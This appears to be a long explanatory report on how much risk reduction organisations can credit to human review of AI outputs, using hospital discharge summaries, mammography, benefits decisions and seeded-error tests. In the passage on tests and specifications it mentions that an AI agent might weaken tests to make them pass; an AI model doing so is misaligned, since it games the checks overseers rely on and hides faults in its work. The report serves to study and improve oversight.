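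The case for having reviewers answer first depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose answering first raises reviewers' accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right, as in the meal experiment. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, reviewers gain about 5 right answers in every 100 and lose about 4. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they gain about 1 and lose about 5. That net loss might still be worthwhile if a missed error is much more harmful than a false rejection.

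Requiring reviewers to give their own answer before they see the AI's can take a lot of time, because they have to do the task themselves. Answering "normal" or "abnormal" takes seconds, but it would be impractical to have a doctor write a discharge letter before reading the AI's draft. A pharmacist could instead list the patient's drugs from the prescription chart and then open the draft. Reviewers may also get around the requirement by typing anything that unlocks the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that such forcing measures helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. They also found that people tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes when using the designs they liked and trusted most, so an organisation that chooses the interface its staff prefer may catch fewer errors.

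Even if it changes no one's mind, having reviewers record their own answers before seeing the AI's gives the organisation a baseline for their unaided performance on real work, provided that they take the first answer seriously.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Both previous changes require reviewers to spend more time on each output. An organisation can instead have people review fewer, well-chosen outputs. Many AI systems produce a confidence score with each answer, so the organisation can set a threshold, automatically accept answers that score above it and send the rest to a person.

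Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and the agency sends the 200 least confident ones to caseworkers, who catch 80% of the errors they see:

| | Confident | Doubtful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Caught by caseworkers | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| **Errors that get through** | **10** | **8** | **18** |

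The caseworkers review a fifth of the decisions and stop 64% of the errors. If they had reviewed 200 decisions chosen at random, they would have seen about 10 errors and caught 8, which is about 16% of all the errors. One in five of the cases they review contains an error, instead of one in twenty, which should help keep them alert.

But caseworkers never see the 10 errors among the 800 confident decisions, so even perfect caseworkers could not raise the overall catch rate above 80%. If the risk assessment reports the 80% that caseworkers achieve on doubtful cases as the catch rate for the whole system, it overstates the protection. The agency can audit the confident decisions, but a small audit would provide little information, because a random sample of 100 would contain one error or none about two times in three.

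All this also depends on the score being lower when the AI is wrong, which is hard to achieve. In *Algorithmic Guardrails for Echocardiography AI*, Kabra, Al-Kindi and Balakrishnan (2026) worked with two AI models that use ultrasound videos to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They trained a separate model on past cases to predict how far off each estimate would be, rather than using the models' own confidence, and withheld the estimates with the highest predicted error.

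For the older model, EchoNet, the average error over all the test patients' scans was 6.1 percentage points:

| Share of scans on which the hospital uses EchoNet's estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 points |
| 50% | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 3.9 points |

A hospital that sent half of its scans to people would thus reduce the average error on the rest by less than one point. To reduce that error to 5 points, the hospital would have to send about 57% of its scans to people, though this estimate is very uncertain. The method helped less with the newer model, PanEcho. Kabra and colleagues suggest that models trained on large, varied data may make more scattered errors, which are harder to predict. If so, the method could become less effective as models improve.

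Their study also includes an example of an error that looks like a healthy result. Doctors sometimes inject a contrast agent to make the heart easier to see. On these scans, EchoNet estimated an ejection fraction between 50% and 70% almost regardless of the true value, and was off by nearly 15 points on average. A failing heart with a true value of 30% could come out at 60%, and that number alone would not make a reader suspicious. EchoNet's training videos included no contrast scans. In the test data, these scans came disproportionately from patients with obesity and patients with weaker hearts.

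A model that predicts errors from past cases can learn to flag the kinds of scan an AI tends to misread once a hospital has enough examples, but it can't be expected to flag a kind of scan the hospital has just introduced. When someone already knows about a weakness, a fixed rule is safer. For example, the hospital could send every contrast scan to a person, whatever error score the model gives it.

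### A second AI as critic

An organisation can have a second AI look for mistakes in the first AI's output and show the reviewer what it finds, instead of relying on the first AI's confidence. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained on code that included bugs people had inserted deliberately. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than the human reviewers OpenAI paid. When the code contained mistakes that a language model had made on its own, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones 63% of the time.

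The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

Newer models are much stronger. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested several on longer documents, planting ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers by altering some sentences and deleting others. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, but running the same model three times revealed no new errors. An organisation that wants a second critic should therefore probably use a different model rather than run the first one again.

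All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Readers need that statement to judge whether the researchers selected the flattering results. Human reviewers of clinical notes also have trouble with omissions, so a human reviewer and an AI critic together may still miss them. A checklist of what every document must contain seems a better remedy, because a person or program then has to look for each item.

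The test did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and at most 71 of them could have been about separate planted errors. The other 441 or so may include real flaws in the original papers, sensible suggestions and nonsense, in unknown proportions. Sorting through them at two minutes each would take a person almost 15 hours. The 11 listed systems together made about 3,600 comments, many presumably duplicates, so getting the 93 would require a lot of reading.

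Litvak tested only AI systems, so it is also unclear how many of the 100 errors a human expert would have found. Litvak used another AI to check whether each comment matched a planted error, and only spot-checked the results. The planted errors may also differ from those that real authors make. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found almost all of them, which shows how much a figure like 71% depends on the choice of errors. An organisation should run such a test on its own kind of document before it relies on a critic.

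The critic is cheap to run, and most of the expense is the reviewer's time. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, while Refine.ink, a specialised commercial tool, cost about $50 and found 57 errors, although it found some that the other systems missed. A reviewer may also start to assume there is no problem where the critic flags none, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when the AI failed to mark a cancer.

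### Two readers, with the AI deciding where the second one looks

Organisations with the resources have long involved a second person in important decisions. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, in which Swedish doctors using AI found more cancers with less reading, used a different arrangement. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and gave the radiologists decision support. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

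In the final results, which Sánchez summarises, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and in both groups it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which include those the readers missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Most of the additional cancers detected with AI were small, invasive tumours, which an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of real benefit. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

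Several features of the design may explain why people and AI did well together here. One is that every mammogram still had a human reader, however low the AI's score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A programme that showed radiologists only the top-scoring mammograms would have missed the other 12.9%.

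The programme also used a second reader for the mammograms that contained most of the cancers. Radiologists could check a suspicious spot just by looking at it. They specialised in reading mammograms and could have done the job without the AI. MASAI compared one complete way of working with another, so it can't show which of these features mattered, and a benefits agency that copied one of them might not get the same result. Its overall results also don't show what share of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

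In another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This prevents the AI from influencing the first two opinions, but it saves no reading time unless the AI replaces one of the radiologists.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a radiologist gave the first opinion and another radiologist reviewed it. The odds that reviewers would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and reviewers did not overturn enough of them to make up the difference. At a realistic rate of cancer, the workflow with the AI first would have called back 20.8% of women for more tests,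 compared with 16.8% when a radiologist went first.

Having a second person read every output doubles the cost of review, and the second reader corrects the first reader's mistake only if they don't make the same one. It costs much less to use the AI's score to choose which outputs get a second reader. If the hospital with 20 reviewers gave a second check to only the riskiest tenth of its discharge summaries, it would need about 22 reviewers rather than 40.

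### Replacing judgement with a mechanical check

Some errors can be caught without human judgement. If the hospital keeps its prescription charts in a database, simple software can compare the medication list in each draft letter with the chart and flag every missing drug and every dose that differs. It will check the two-thousandth letter as reliably as the first. Because the chart lists what should be in the letter, the software also finds omissions, which people and AI critics are bad at finding. The pharmacist can then spend the four minutes on questions that the chart can't be used to answer, such as whether the prescription was sensible.

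Programmers do something similar with tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A failed test is strong evidence of a fault in the code or the test, but a passed test is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because it covers only the inputs somebody thought of. Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added many more tests to a standard set of 164 programming problems. GPT-4's solutions passed the original tests on 88% of the problems, but passed the larger set on only 76%. About one in seven of the solutions that had looked correct were wrong.

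To use a proof checker, a programmer writes down in a formal language exactly what the code must do. Someone (increasingly an AI) then supplies a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. The checker verifies each step, and if the proof passes, a person doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is.

The person still has to read the statement that the proof establishes. Suppose a programmer wants code that sorts a list of patients by age, and writes the specification "each patient in the output must be at least as old as the one before". The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same patients as the input, so code that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept a proof that it does.

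The same mistake is possible with tests, particularly if one AI writes both the code and the tests, since it may misunderstand the task the same way both times. An agent might also weaken the tests to make them pass, so the organisation should prevent the agent from editing them.

Writing a good specification can take longer than writing the code, and for many outputs nobody knows how to write one. For example, no formal rule determines whether a letter to a grieving family is kind enough. Where a specification is possible, though, it can reduce how much people have to review. The hospital's pharmacists would have to approve the rules for comparing medication lists once, and again whenever the rules change, instead of reading 2,000 lists a day. Three of them could spend a week checking the rules, and they would need to be careful, because if the rules treat two strengths of the same drug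 as identical, the software will approve every letter that confuses them.

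## Deciding how much risk reduction to credit

However the hospital designs its review step, its risk assessment still needs a figure for the errors that get through. Suppose 3% of its 2,000 AI-drafted discharge summaries a day contain a material error, meaning one that could affect the patient's care. Without review, 60 faulty summaries would go out each day. With review, the number depends on the catch rate:

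| Catch rate | Errors caught per day | Errors that get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57 | 3 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 16% | about 10 | about 50 |

Even the lowest rate is realistic for some reviewers. It is higher than the share of testers who refused a dangerous coding command (13.6%) and lower than the share of wrong suggestions that inexperienced radiologists corrected in the mammography experiment (20%).

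Reviewers may also wrongly change some of the 1,940 correct drafts. If they do this to 5% of them, that is 97 false rejections a day, more than the 57 errors they would catch at a 95% catch rate. If every false rejection made a summary wrong, 100 wrong summaries would go out each day even at that catch rate, compared with 60 without review. But many of the changes will be harmless, such as a reworded sentence or a call to confirm a dose. At a 95% catch rate, review does more good than harm if the average false rejection is less than about 59% as harmful as a missed error (57 ÷ 97). At a 16% catch rate, it has to be less than about 10% as harmful.

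### A ceiling from ordinary records

An assessor can sometimes rule out a high catch rate without running a test. Reviewers change or reject a draft when they catch an error, so they can't catch more errors than they change or reject drafts. Suppose the hospital's records show that reviewers change or reject 0.5% of drafts, or 10 a day. Even if all 10 contained errors, the reviewers would have caught only 10 of the day's 60 errors, or 17%.

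In general, with e, c and f again standing for the error rate, the catch rate and the false rejection rate,

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The last term can't be negative, so the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

This calculation can show that a catch rate is low, but not that it is high. If reviewers change 10% of drafts, the ceiling is above 100%, which is of no use to the assessor because all 200 changes could be to correct drafts. The records also have to include every way reviewers make corrections. If clinicians often phone the ward to have the summary fixed in another system, the true catch rate may be above the apparent ceiling.

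*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the same two rates. Ghanem writes that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says".

To measure the AI's error rate, people other than the reviewers need to check a random sample of the original drafts against the patients' records, including drafts that reviewers approved, and they need more time than the reviewers get. If the hospital instead counted only the 10 errors a day that reviewers found, the AI would appear to have an error rate of 0.5% and the reviewers a catch rate of 100%.

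The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has audits of this kind. Each month, state auditors take a random sample of households, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. They count a payment as an error only if it is wrong by more than a set amount ($56 in fiscal year 2024). The hospital also has to decide, before its audit begins, what counts as a material error.

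A small audit leaves the ceiling on the catch rate uncertain. If auditors find 15 errors in 500 drafts, the estimated error rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8% to 4.9%. With an override rate of 0.5%, the ceiling is then between about 10% and 28%. An assessor who says that reviewers catch "at most" a certain share of errors should use 28%.

Errors found after review put another ceiling on the share that reviewers catch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect came to light during review, after review but before the work went into use, or once it was in use. Suppose the hospital's reviewers find 10 errors in a day's drafts, and patients and family doctors later report 5 more. The reviewers caught at most 10 of 15, or 67%, and probably a smaller share, since some errors go unreported.

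### Seeded errors

To estimate the catch rate itself, the hospital can place drafts with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. Software inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-rays of roughly 1–4% of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports it, and then shows the screener whether the threat was real. Many countries require airports to use such a system.

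Suppose the hospital seeds 60 errors and its reviewers catch 48. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. If reviewers catch real errors at the same rate, about 12 of the 60 real errors a day get through, with a range of 7 to 19. With four times as many seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

The hospital should spread the 60 over about a month. Seeding them all in one day would double the number of errors, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. The software also has to stop every seeded summary from leaving the hospital, even if a reviewer approves it.

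The interval accounts for chance in a small sample, but not for seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate images from an airport's system. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed unrealistic scenes. In one type of flaw, a weapon appears to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe.

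Seeded tests can still be informative. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million responses to seeded images by 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared these with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the seeded images tended to do better in the covert tests. But the screeners as a group caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the seeded images, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on seeded images to find 90% of real threats.

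To make seeded errors realistic, the hospital can copy real mistakes from its audit into other drafts, and it should record the type of each one. Suppose the 60 seeded errors were 30 wrong doses, of which reviewers caught 29, and 30 missing drugs, of which they caught 19. If three-quarters of the AI's real errors are missing drugs and the rest are wrong doses, the expected catch rate is 72% rather than 80%, and 17 errors a day get through instead of 12.

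Sixty seeded errors are also far too few to rank individual reviewers, because with 20 reviewers each would see about three. Buser and colleagues found that a screener needed to see about 100 images for a score reliable enough for rough comparisons, and on average more than 200 if the score would have consequences for the screener.

### When reviewers expect a test

People may work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had local staff organise covert tests at airports, then hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 of them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. TSA officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed secret. At 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted, officials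 had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise.

Laboratories have the same problem. Most forensic laboratories rely entirely on tests that their examiners know about in advance, according to *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (2020). *Blind testing in firearms* points out that these tests don't resemble ordinary casework in packaging or paperwork. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work to concentrate on the test sample. They may also analyse it several times and report the average, although they would analyse a real sample only once.

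The hospital can tell its reviewers that it seeds errors without telling them when. The seeded drafts should arrive in the normal queue, look like any others and come with a matching patient record. If reviewers spent six minutes on seeded drafts and four on the rest, they may have recognised the test, but correcting an error also takes time. It is fairer to compare review times for the seeded drafts they approved with those for the other drafts they approved.

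Few organisations have published results of this kind. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no published test in which AI agents' work was seeded with flaws to see whether reviewers at the leading AI companies would catch them. They expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in practice.

### Two checks that miss the same errors

If one reviewer misses too much, an organisation may add another. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as it does with the two people who must confirm a face match. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors when tested separately. If their misses are unrelated, 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, or about 10 a day for the hospital.

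If the first reviewer misses 40% of errors and the second catches only 20% of those, then 32% of errors (0.4 × 0.8) get past both, or about 19 a day. The second reviewer can still catch 60 of every 100 errors overall, made up of 52 of the 60 that the first reviewer caught and 8 of the 40 that the first reviewer missed.

Ghanem gives the general formula for the chance that a system makes an error and a checker misses it. This chance is the system's average error rate times the checker's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates. The covariance is positive when the system tends to make errors on the same cases where the checker tends to miss them. The same formula works for two reviewers. In the example, the covariance is 0.32 − 0.16 = 0.16, so ignoring it halves the estimated residual risk.

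Such overlap can arise even between people who work separately. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

Tests with seeded errors may also overstate how many of the AI's own errors reviewers catch. The AI's errors may be the ones that look most plausible, whereas a person inventing errors may choose more obvious ones. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the AI's own errors and independently seeded ones. If the hospital's reviewers missed 20% of the seeded errors, but an audit finds that they missed 40% of the AI's own, the ratio is 2 and the assessment should use a catch rate of 60%.

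The arithmetic for two reviewers also applies when an AI checks its own work and a person then reads its account. Suppose the AI corrects 60% of the errors in its drafts, and clinicians working only from the patient's record also catch 60%. The remaining errors reach clinicians with a note that the medication list matches the chart. If clinicians rely on the note and don't open the chart, they might catch only 20% of these errors. Again 32% of the original errors get through, instead of the 16% that may appear in the assessment.

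Reviewers can catch far fewer of an AI's errors when they see its output, as happened when British breast-screening readers examined cancers that the AI had missed. The catch rate in a risk assessment therefore has to come from reviewers who saw everything the AI will show them in daily use.

### Trying a range of catch rates

Before it has test results, an organisation can find out how much its decision depends on the catch rate. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, did this with a simulation based on SNAP's audits. From October 2027, states whose payment errors are 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. In the simulation, an AI flags possible mistakes in caseworkers' decisions, and an experienced reviewer checks each flag before the state pays.

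Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flags 80% of the errors that are visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they therefore correct 64% of the visible errors, if reviewers have time for every flag. Chohlas-Wood then changed the reviewers' success rate to 60% and 100% and counted how many of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above 6% could get below it:

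| Flagged errors that reviewers correct | Below 6% with AI flags only | Below 6% with AI flags and risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In the version with risk scores, reviewers check the flags first and then search unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rates most likely to contain errors.

Even perfect reviewers leave six jurisdictions above the threshold if they check only the AI's flags. One reason is that the AI can't flag income that an applicant never reported. Changing the assumption about which kinds of error the AI can detect moved the number of jurisdictions that reach the target with flags alone from 14 to 27, a larger effect than changing the reviewers' success rate. A state that plans to rely on flags should therefore find out early what the AI can detect.

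The 80% figures are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood says real performance may differ. The simulated reviewers also fail at random, whereas real ones would probably keep failing on the same difficult cases.

The hospital can do the same calculation by hand. With catch rates of 60%, 80% and 100%, it would let through 24, 12 and 0 errors a day. It could go ahead at any of these rates if it could accept 25 errors a day, but if it could accept only 15, the decision would depend on the catch rate, which it hasn't measured, so it should run the test first.

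### Full, partial or no credit

An assessor can decide how much credit to give by asking what evidence there is for the catch rate:

| Credit | Evidence | Catch rate to use |
|---|---|---|
| **Full** | An unannounced test with realistic errors, using the current AI system, reviewers and workload | The measured rate, or the low end of its interval if errors can cause serious harm |
| **Partial** | A test that differs from daily work, for example because reviewers knew about it or worked at another hospital | A lower rate than the test found, with reasons, and never above the ceiling from ordinary records |
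| **None** | No relevant test, or reviewers who lack the time, information or power to correct errors | Zero |

Even with full credit, the assessment has to count the errors that reviewers miss. If the hospital's unannounced test meets the conditions in the first row, the hospital can claim that review stops about 80% of material errors, or 68% if it has to be cautious. The claim covers only the types of error in the test.

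No formula converts the result of an imperfect test into the right partial credit. If reviewers caught 80% of errors in an announced test, the hospital might credit them with catching 50%, but it would have to explain why and give a date for a better test. The assessor can then check whether the system would still be acceptable at 30%, in which case the exact figure matters little.

Reviewers who lack time, information or power get no credit even if they did well in a test that gave them those things. The hospital should either repeat the test under everyday conditions or improve the conditions.

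The more serious the harm, the less an organisation can rely on review alone. Suppose one in 100 of the material errors would cause death or lasting injury if it got through. About 219 of these errors would get through each year without review, 44 if review caught 80% of them, and 11 if it caught 95%. None of these numbers looks acceptable. The hospital would need to prevent most of these errors by other means, such as software that blocks any drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy, and credit review only with reducing those that remain.

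The hospital would also need a separate catch rate for the most dangerous errors. If the test included only six of them and reviewers caught all six, the true rate could still be as low as about 60%. For minor errors, such as a misspelt clinic name, the hospital could reasonably use the middle estimate and repeat the test less often.

### When the estimate stops being valid

A catch rate applies only to the combination of AI system, reviewers and workload for which it was measured. A new model can change which kinds of errors occur and how often. Ghanem recommends remeasuring the overlap between a system's errors and its checker's misses after every change of model or vendor, and after any further training.

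Staff changes matter too, especially if less experienced people take over. The volume of work also matters. If the number of drafts rises from 2,000 to 3,000 a day and the hospital hires nobody, each draft gets a third less time.

After any of these changes, the old result can support at most partial credit until the hospital repeats the test. An annual test would be out of date for most of the year if the supplier updated its model every month. If the hospital instead seeds two errors a day, it has about 60 new results each month and can see when the catch rate falls.

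The seeded errors also have to be replaced regularly. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners' scores on seeded images rose over four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognise the images.

### The value of untested review

Giving no credit to untested review may seem too harsh, since a clinician who reads summaries will almost certainly catch some errors. It may also seem unfair to small organisations, which have fewer people to run tests.

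Untested review often has some value, and the rule doesn't require anyone to stop doing it. But the risk reduction could be 16% or 95%, a difference of 47 faulty summaries a day at this hospital. False rejections can also make the overall effect of review negative.

Giving human review too little credit is also easier to notice and correct than giving it too much. If the assessment gives too little, the hospital may pay for a safeguard it doesn't need or delay a useful system, which could leave patients worse off. Managers can see these effects, though, and can correct the mistake by running a test. If the assessment gives too much, faulty summaries reach patients, and nobody has a reason to look for them because, according to the assessment, reviewers have dealt with the problem.

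Testing also takes much less time than the review itself. At 4 minutes each, 60 seeded drafts take reviewers 4 hours, while a single day's 2,000 summaries take about 133 hours. Preparing the seeded drafts and auditing the AI's error rate take longer, but a small clinic could share both jobs with others that use the same software, and then test its own reviewers. If the system would be acceptable even with all 60 errors getting through, the hospital doesn't need to claim any credit for review and can start using the system without a test.
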